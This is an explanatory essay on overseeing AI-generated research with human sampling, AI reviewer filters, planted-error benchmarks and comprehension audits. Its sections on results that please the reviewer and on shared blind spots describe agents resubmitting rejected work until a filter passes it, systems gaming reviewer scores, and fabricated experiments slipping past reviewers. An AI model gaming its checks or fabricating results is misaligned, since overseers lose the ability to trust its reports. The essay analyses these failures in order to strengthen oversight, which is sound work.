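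People overseeing AI agents that write code do worse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants were often highly confident after missing a hidden defect, one that produced no visible failure, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct their confidence. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that people relax quickly when nothing goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed the particular problem.

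Showing readers an AI's review first may not help them find serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed what expert developers paid attention to. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A cautious group would have its readers record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's.

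### Many results lightly or few deeply

Ioannidis reports that Carlisle spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, and more than 24 hours on one of them. Any group with limited hours has to decide whether to study some results this closely if that means leaving others unexamined.

Suppose the group in the running example has 800 hours. Its readers can study 200 random results for four hours each or 800 for one hour each. In four hours they have time to examine the data-cleaning code, and they catch 80% of all errors. In one hour they catch 75% of the unrelated slips but never open the code, so they miss every error from the faulty script.

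| | 200 results, four hours each | 800 results, one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results read | 10 | 40 |
| Unrelated slips found | about 3 | 12 |
| Script errors found | about 5 | 0 |
| Total errors found | 8 | 12 |

Light reading finds 50% more errors than deep reading, because readers get through four times as many results while their overall detection rate falls only from 80% to 30%. If all errors were unrelated slips, light reading would clearly be the better choice. But deep readers have about five chances to trace an error to the script, and tracing one lets the group fix all 300.

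Light reading also gives a misleading error rate. If the group planted only slips, it would measure a detection rate of 75% and estimate that 2% of its results are wrong, when the true figure is 5%. The random tax audits that missed hidden foreign accounts were misleading in much the same way.

The group could instead read 400 results for one hour each, then pick 100 of those at random and give each to a different reader for four hours. That takes the same 800 hours. The deep readers should find about four errors, two or three of them from the script, and the group would see that the light readers had passed those results.

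## Language models as filters for human readers

A language model can give all 10,000 results a light reading, leaving people's 800 hours for deep reading. To use the model as a filter, the group has it score how likely each result is to be wrong, then sets a threshold. People read the results above the threshold if they are looking for errors, or those below it if they are looking for good work. The DeepMind team looked for good work this way when it read the answers that Aletheia's verifier passed.

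Suppose a filter flags 80% of wrong results and 10% of sound ones. In the running example, it flags 400 of the 500 wrong results and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. About 30% of the 1,350 flagged results are wrong, compared with 5% of the whole batch. The 8,650 unflagged results, which nobody reads, still contain 100 errors.

The readers have time for only 200 results, so they can't read everything the filter flags. Raising the threshold would flag fewer results but miss more errors, and lowering it would do the opposite. The table shows three settings of an imaginary filter. The last column assumes that people read 200 of the flagged results, chosen at random.

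| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Results flagged | Errors left among the rest | Errors in the 200 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 440 | 250 | 114 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 1,350 | 100 | 59 |
| Low | 95% | 40% | 4,275 | 25 | 22 |

If people can read only 200 results, they will see the most errors with the high threshold. But if the group plans to publish everything below the threshold, it would publish 250 wrong results with the high threshold, compared with 25 with the low one. The low threshold makes sense only if the group can hold back the thousands of flagged results that nobody has time to read.

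To choose between these settings, the group needs to know how often its filter catches errors and how often it flags sound work. Measuring this requires tests with known errors.

### Tests with planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types: wrong mathematics, inconsistent numbers, misreported citations and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. The reviewers read altered copies of each paper, with up to four errors per copy, and an unaltered copy. Eight of the twelve reviewers were four systems tested with two different prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a long list of instructions on what to check.

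The table gives the share of planted errors that some of these reviewers found. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and look up papers. The researchers built Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and has separate modules for mathematics, numbers and citations.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
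|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |
| Skepthical | – | 71% | – | 77% |

The share of errors a model finds depends so heavily on the model and its instructions that knowing only that an AI reviewed a paper is of very little use. Two small models that other teams had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors. A group that used one of them as a filter would leave nearly every error in the papers it didn't read.

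The benchmark also reports false positives as a share of the flags raised, and most of these rates are low. A filter's false-alarm rate, however, is the share of sound results that it flags. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Because real papers contain many small faults, a filter that flagged every paper with at least one fault might flag nearly all of them, as the GPT-5 checker did. To be useful as a filter, a reviewer also has to judge how serious each fault is.

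Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems. A group that filters proofs written in ordinary prose should probably expect many false alarms.

Language models did most of the grading in this benchmark. One of the researchers checked 132 of their decisions about whether a reviewer had found an error, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had counted an error as found and the researcher disagreed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

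### Experts judge the criticisms

Much of reviewing is a matter of judgment, unlike finding planted errors, which have definite answers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read each paper's code and supplementary files.

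The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the human referee they considered best on each paper. This comparison may favor the models, since each could make at most five criticisms per paper while the human referees averaged about nine, some of which were bound to be minor. Between 14% and 18% of the models' criticisms were incorrect or unclear, versus 8% for the best human referees.

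Some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper about air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction and gives the equation. The scientists noted 37 cases in which a model reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. They complained even more often, in 54 cases, that the models lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail to repeat its analysis, but researchers at CERN ordinarily keep that material inside the collaboration.

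The models were better than people at tedious checks. They opened the submitted code and compared it with the text. One of the scientists admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct.

Of the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, important and well supported, about two in five appeared in none of the three AI reviews. A journal that used the three models as a filter and sent people only the problems in the AI reviews would have lost those criticisms. This is only a rough indication of what the models miss. The study can't give a detection rate because nobody had a complete list of what was wrong with the 82 papers.

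### Cutting back unfounded criticism

A filter wastes readers' time when it sends them to a problem that isn't there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, built EquiReview-R to reduce this waste. The system takes an existing AI review and keeps, narrows or drops each criticism after looking for evidence for and against it. It then searches for problems the review missed.

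After the system checked the existing criticisms in reviews of 271 AI papers, the share of reviews with at least one major criticism that should have been dropped or narrowed fell from 15.5% to 8.1%. The share that missed a major problem fell slightly, from 14.4% to 12.5%. When the researchers instead gave the original reviewer the same amount of extra computation to look for more problems, its reviews got longer, and 17.3% of them contained an unfounded major criticism. At least for this system, extra computation was more useful for checking old criticisms than for finding new ones.

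EquiReview-R also labels each review as finished, needing another round, or needing something the system lacks, such as a missing file or an expert's opinion. It marked 142 of the 271 reviews as finished, and eight of those (5.6%) had missed a major problem. A filter that flags uncertain cases is attractive for a group with few readers, because they can start with those papers.

However, other language models searched for the missed problems and judged whether they were real. A flaw that no model recognised would not be counted, so the 5.6% could be much too low. Zhang and colleagues describe the judgments as a repeatable measurement, not as scientific truth. Experts would have to read a random sample of the 142 finished reviews, along with the papers, to estimate how many problems every model missed.

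### Choosing promising work

A group might also want a filter to find the results most worth studying, whether or not they contain mistakes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a closely related skill by asking models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Ten researchers rated proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their ratings with a partner and then revised them. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark therefore includes only 92 pairs of proposals, for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. On these pairs, other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answer an estimated 77% of the time.

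The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost all the others did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the models are hard to rank.

Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Reversing the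 order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism if the test is meant to measure what models could do with more help, but a filter for thousands of results will usually also work quickly and from limited information. On this evidence, a group should trust language models more to find a wrong number than to choose which ideas deserve a week of someone's time.

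### Filters in use

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, describe an interface that helps people choose which papers to study. They tried it on the first 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. The interface plots each paper by its score from an AI reviewer and by how novel it is compared with the rest of the batch. It suggests starting with the papers above the median on both.

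The scores separate the papers poorly. About three quarters of the scores lie between 5.0 and 6.0, so two papers on opposite sides of the median may have almost the same score. The novelty measure is the average rarity of a paper's keywords, so unusual wording could make an ordinary paper look original.

The scores come from PaperReview.ai, the website of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues included that reviewer in their astrophysics test, where it found 41% of the planted errors overall and 9% of the citation errors. If it does about as well on FARS papers, a high score is weak evidence that a paper is right. Pal and Mueller warn that mistakes by the writing and reviewing systems may compound. They also caution that experts in the papers' fields have not yet evaluated the interface.

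The interface may be more useful for finding classes of error than for choosing individual papers. It groups the reviewer's complaints and shows which ones occur together and how they change over time. Weak comparisons with earlier methods, for example, were more common in papers with low scores. The same AI reviewer supplied both the complaints and the scores, so this correlation partly reflects which flaws that reviewer penalizes. Still, a complaint that appears in 30 papers is an obvious place for a person to look for a common cause.

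Kim and colleagues report that AAAI-26, an AI conference, used AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track, and that the journal NEJM AI is trying them in a fast-track process. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a language model gave feedback to the human reviewers. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the feedback led reviewers to revise their reports and engage more with authors' replies. The trial tested whether AI can help people who are already reading a paper, which is much safer than using it to decide which papers go unread.

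Close agreement between AI reviewers' verdicts and a conference's final decisions wouldn't prove that the AI was a good filter. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model that closely matched a committee's decisions could share its oversights, while a model that matched them no better than a second committee did could still be good at finding errors.

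### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

The main objection to these filters is that the model reviewing a result may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If both wrongly accept a certain statistical test as suitable for the data, the reviewer will pass every analysis that misuses it. The errors remaining in the results that people don't read would then be the ones the authoring model makes most consistently.

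Suppose the filter in the running example catches 80% of the 200 unrelated slips but none of the 300 errors from the faulty data-cleaning script, because a model from the same family wrote the script. It flags 160 wrong results and leaves 340 unread. If the group had measured the filter on planted slips, it would expect the filter to miss only about 100 of the 500 errors. Reading every flagged result would not reveal the script's errors, because none of them were flagged.

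The evidence that AI reviewers make similar criticisms comes mainly from Kim and colleagues. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI models, and in 3% when both were human. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because longer lists of criticisms match in a smaller share of pairs. Two identical lists of four different criticisms would match in 25% of pairs, but two identical lists of nine would match in only 11%. After adjusting for length, the AI reviewers still overlapped roughly three times as much as the human ones.

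These three models came from different companies, so using a second model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. The benefit depends on how often the two filters miss the same errors. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 20 of the 500 errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 100 still get through, and the second filter catches nothing new. Two filters whose false alarms are unrelated would also flag 19% of sound results, compared with 10% for one filter.

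The results on planted errors are more encouraging. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the correlations between different systems' detections on the astrophysics papers. These ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that two systems find exactly the same errors. For Skepthical and Claude Code with the long instructions, the correlation was 0.27. Together, these two would have found a little over 80% of the planted errors. Skepthical alone found 71%, and the pair would have found 89% if their misses had been unrelated. Their detections were almost independent for errors in numbers and citations.

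The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues gave three models the same tools and the same request, and measured which points they raised. The other study tested whether Skepthical and Claude Code, which work in quite different ways, detected definite mistakes. Varying what the reviewers do may therefore matter as much as varying the model. But language models also planted the errors in the benchmark, so the benchmark contains only mistakes that a model could generate and can't show how many blind spots all models share.

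### Giving the reviewer the code and data

Reviewers who have only the text cannot detect some errors, such as a made-up experiment whose numbers are plausible and consistent. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) met this problem while developing a system that extends existing papers. The risks they list in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* include the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions and the possibility of gaming review scores.

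A reviewer with the code and saved output can check whether the experiment took place, whichever language model the reviewer is based on. For errors that leave a trace in the records, this is the best reply to the objection that the author and reviewer share blind spots, because whether a log file exists doesn't depend on what either of them believes. A program can often do the comparison without a language model. A badly designed experiment with accurate records would still pass, as in the audit of XCIENTIST.

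Reviewers also have to use the access they get. In the planted-error test, Claude Code could download the papers an article cited but never did. Skepthical's design forces it to read them, and in astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no programs to check the numbers and found fewer errors than the same model without tools. A group should therefore make the important checks required and record whether each one ran.

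### Results that please the reviewer

A filter's overall detection rate can fall, even if the filter doesn't change, when an agent can revise and resubmit rejected results. If each attempt at a wrong result has an independent 20% chance of passing, about half of the wrong results will have passed after three attempts. The filter still catches 80% of errors on each attempt, but the agent keeps only the versions that pass.

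The same thing can happen gradually if developers train a system on a reviewer's scores, or simply keep the settings that score best. The results may improve, or they may only come to match what the reviewer scores highly, and developers can't tell which from the scores alone. Papers from Jr. AI Scientist scored 5.75 with an AI reviewer, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems. But Miyai and colleagues and the reviewers at a conference for AI-written research found important weaknesses in the Jr. AI Scientist papers. This doesn't prove that anyone gamed the score, but it is a good reason to keep a second reviewer whose verdicts the agents and their developers don't use to improve the results.

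### Reading what the filter passes

To look for blind spots that all the models share, people have to read a random sample of the results the filter passed. If the filter misses every error from the script, 340 of the 8,890 unflagged results are wrong. People who read a random 100 of the unflagged results have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one that the script spoiled. If the reader then looks at the script and traces the error to it, the group can fix all 300 results that the script spoiled.

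A random sample of 100 unflagged results is much less useful for confirming that a good filter works. If the filter catches 80% of all errors, about 1.2% of the unflagged results are wrong, so the sample will contain about one error on average. Even if readers find none, the error rate could still be 3%. Readers are also more likely to miss errors this rare, though mixing the unflagged results with flagged ones and hiding the filter's verdicts may help.

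To do this, the group has to read fewer flagged results. If it splits its 200 readings evenly, it will see about 30 errors among the flagged results from the 80% filter instead of 59. It can use the weights described earlier to combine the two halves into an estimate for the whole batch. If it read only flagged results, it would see more errors in every batch, but it would never discover a mistake that its filter and its agents shared.

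## Reading to check and reading to understand

A group with a perfect filter would have no errors left to look for. Its members might still read to learn why a theorem is true or to find a method they can use on another problem, since they can't get either from a verdict of "correct".

The numbers 5 and 13 make a small example. Each is the sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, since 65 = 8² + 1². Anyone can check this in seconds without learning whether it is a coincidence. It isn't, because of an identity that holds for all numbers:

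(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac + bd)² + (ad − bc)²

A reader who knows the identity can work out that 5 × 29 = 12² + 1², and can do the same for any other product of this kind.

### Two aims, two reading lists

Someone reading to check should choose results that are doubtful or would have serious consequences if wrong. Someone reading to understand should choose results that contain a new method, explain other results or would be good to teach. The table applies both aims to some imaginary results.

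| Result | Read to check it? | Read to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing calculation by a standard method | Yes, because an error could harm patients | No, because the method is familiar |
| Proof with a new method, already checked in Lean | Only the statement and definitions | Yes |
| Long case-by-case proof, without a Lean file, of a lemma that 40 other proofs use | Yes, because an error would spread | Probably not |
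| Short new proof of a theorem from 1900 | Hardly, because nobody doubts the theorem | Yes, if it explains more than the old proof |

Risk-based selection can't produce the second list, because it gives no weight to what a correct proof could teach. Yet mathematicians often study theorems that nobody doubts. For example, they prize the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after others had first proved the theorem (DeMillo and Lipton, *The Industrialization of Noise*, 2026).

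Checking and understanding also call for different ways of reading. A checker can stop at the first fatal error but must read even the dull steps, where a slip is easy to miss. A learner can skip those steps but may need to go over the main idea several times and try it on another problem.

### The case that people must absorb a result

The American mathematician William Thurston made the classic case for understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which Ng (2026) quotes at length in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*. One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation, which caused much controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with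 doubts about the theorem and arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. He compared this with beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes, then find that they didn't really want the list.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, former research mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes one of his own theorems, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation, but he considers the definitions the better work. If he is right, people who choose machine-written papers by the fame of the theorem may miss more valuable work, and they should also look for definitions that others could use.

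On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, summarises their reasoning. Solving a famous problem used to mean finding a new insight, method or concept. Talks, discussions and repeated simplification then turned the solution into something students could learn, sometimes over decades or centuries. AI companies now treat the number of solved problems as a measure of their models. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the conditions that produce new ideas. They also complain that companies announce solutions too hastily to extract the new ideas or cite earlier work.

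The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a blog on AI and mathematics. Tao had given a more general version of the argument in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). The goals of mathematics, such as solving problems, building theories and training students, used to advance together, so progress on one was a fair sign of progress on the others. When companies push hard on one goal, progress on it can stop being a sign of progress on the rest. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

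DeMillo and Lipton go further, arguing that a machine-written proof nobody can read isn't really a proof. They say it conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that its usefulness is "effectively zero". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they had argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which others read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it.

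The philosophical paper *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) accepts that AI can be useful to mathematicians, but argues that AI-generated imitations of their writing, however good, can't replace their own reasoning.

### The case for using results before anyone understands them

Knowing whether a statement is true can be very valuable, even without understanding why. An engineer whose program relies on a theorem needs to know that it is true, and a mathematician who learns that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, shares most of Thurston's and Bessis's values but doesn't accept that proving theorems is always just a stand-in for something else. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that knowing a statement is true has value, sometimes enormous,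 whether or not he finds the proof illuminating. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to have the answer but wouldn't consider the work finished.

Even perfect checking would leave people with the problem of choosing what to learn. The mathematician Daniel Litt has written an essay about a library of all proofs. A visitor could look up any provable statement and rely on it, so nobody would need to read for errors. But most of the books would concern statements no one would ever ask about, and the visitor would still need a reason to choose one book over another.

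Others expect mathematicians to come to understand these proofs eventually. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in one of the responses that Proofs and Prompts published that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He suggests that interpreting an AI's proof may similarly take "a village of mathematicians." His employer builds such systems, but his example is good.

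Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, argues in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that an AI proof should make a readable one easier to find, because people who know a statement is true needn't worry that they are wasting their time. He adds that top chess players have learned from programs whose moves often seem incomprehensible. The response to the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence for his view. Within five days, people using AI had produced a 265-page guide and a far shorter Lean proof.

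Bessis's experience is evidence on the other side. He once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but came to think that claiming the result had removed the incentive. DeMillo and Lipton report a similar worry from Tao, that undigested machine solutions discourage people from exploring other routes to the same theorem.

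Which effect is stronger probably depends on the theorem. The fame of the Riemann hypothesis attracted people to explain its proof, whereas a minor conjecture from OpenAI's release may attract nobody. Idrissi points out that people won't find the useful results, connect them and explain them just because the results exist. A group that wants explanations of its agents' less famous results will probably have to pay people to write them, or at least give the writers credit.

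### Does understanding catch errors that checking misses?

A computer can confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement, so reading for understanding might also find errors that a formal check can't. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler, around 1750, had in mind solids without holes or cavities, but mathematicians didn't yet have the concepts to say so. They argued for another hundred years before they could define such solids rigorously.

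This example supports the claim less than it seems to. Mathematicians understood the formula, yet they still took generations to find and deal with the exceptions. A proof assistant such as Lean would have required a definition of "solid" at the start. If the definition had included picture frames, nobody could have completed the proof. If it had excluded them, Lean would have accepted the proof, and only a person could have noticed that the theorem covered less than its title suggested.

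The Erdős problems are better evidence. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 missed the intended question. To notice this, readers needed to know what Erdős had meant to ask, but they didn't need to understand the proofs deeply. The same is true of a Lean file that states a different theorem from the one in the paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that the difficulty with formal proofs lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

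Asking for an explanation may also protect people against faults in the checking software. DeMillo and Lipton describe a run of bugs in Lean during the summer of 2026. Its kernel accepted some invalid AI-written proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that you can start with any positive whole number and eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. A separate checker, Nanoda, also missed the fault because it shared the kernel's blind spots. A mathematician who asked how the disproof worked would presumably not have got a convincing answer.

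But people who understand a subject well can still miss an ordinary mistake in logic. *The Reader Number* cites a false theorem by the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, which stood for 22 years. Carlos Simpson had published a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013. He became a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

So the claim seems right about errors of meaning and doubtful about errors of logic. Nobody appears to have measured the difference. Researchers could do so by giving the same misstated theorems to two groups of readers, asking one group to judge whether they are correct and the other to prepare a lecture on them. Until then, a specialist in the problem is probably the best person to examine the statement of a Lean-checked proof.

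Idrissi gives a reason to keep checking systems that have been reliable so far. An update, a new subject or a different way of choosing problems could change how often a system makes mistakes, and people who had stopped checking wouldn't know. Continued audits find individual errors and keep the evidence for trusting the system up to date.

### Auditing what people understand

DeMillo and Lipton propose a simple test of whether anyone has understood a machine-written result. They want the company that produced the results to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the theorem and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance would certify nothing, but a bad talk would hurt the company's reputation. The test makes the company do the work of selection,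 but the company can pick the theorem its staff understand best, so a good talk would show little about the other results.

In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies developing the most advanced AI, auditors choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. One reason for concern is a set of randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without being significantly faster on average.

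An audit programme has six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors learn about the company's systems, methods and standards.
2. **Monitoring.** They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and watch for signs that people have stopped reading, such as fewer review comments per line.
3. **Selection.** Within a fixed budget, they choose work that is important or new, shows warning signs, or comes from a part of the company they haven't covered. They also choose some at random.
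4. **The audit.** They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. It might last 90 minutes.
5. **Response.** The people questioned can correct the draft report or appeal to a review board, and the company deals with any failure.
6. **Strategic updates.** Auditors report trends to the company's leaders and revise the grading rules.

The auditors can drop an audit during preparation if they find good evidence that people engaged with the work, unless the audit was picked at random. Dropping those would mean the random audits were no longer a fair sample.

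In the meeting, people can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Each important aspect of the work must have at least one person there who can explain it. The standard is highest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the decisions made during the work. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the work, so last-minute study shouldn't help.

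| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can explain each important aspect well enough | None, though auditors may make recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a less critical area, or an expert has recently left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | People don't understand something important | The company pauses releases that depend on the work until auditors confirm that the gap is closed |

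If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. The company should not discipline the people questioned, because discipline would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, drafted by an AI model and edited by them. In one, a team leader says that test runs that stop early drop out of the ranking, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails, although all the usual measures of code review looked healthy. In the other, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. He can't justify leaving out the first, but he can discuss what happened and what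 he doesn't know, so his team passes. A comprehension audit can therefore pass a faulty conclusion, so the company still needs someone to check the results as well.

The next table, from Bodkin and colleagues, shows how many audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure, calculated with the formula for random samples.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
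|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers rest on the assumptions that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. The second assumption matters most if the auditors concentrate on a few teams. Suppose a company has many teams of equal size, and a quarter of them understand none of their work while the rest understand all of it. With 17 audits spread at random across the company, the chance of finding a failure is still 99%. If the auditors save time by doing all 17 in four randomly chosen teams, the chance drops to 68%.

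The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise 70%, they need 24 audits instead of 17. And a single failure doesn't show how common the problem is. Even if only 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time. If all 17 pass, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

The audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues call the lack of real-world experience an important limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

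The proposed pilot would have two auditors conduct 22 audits over three months, with no binding consequences. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding. Two auditors would grade each audit separately, and Bodkin and colleagues want them to agree at least 90% of the time.

Agreement between two auditors wouldn't prove that the audits work, because the same confident answer can fool both. If the pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot couldn't show which. It could show this if the company planted a few cases, much as researchers plant errors in papers. A few volunteers would answer questions about another team's work as if it were their own, and the company would count how often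 the auditors noticed.
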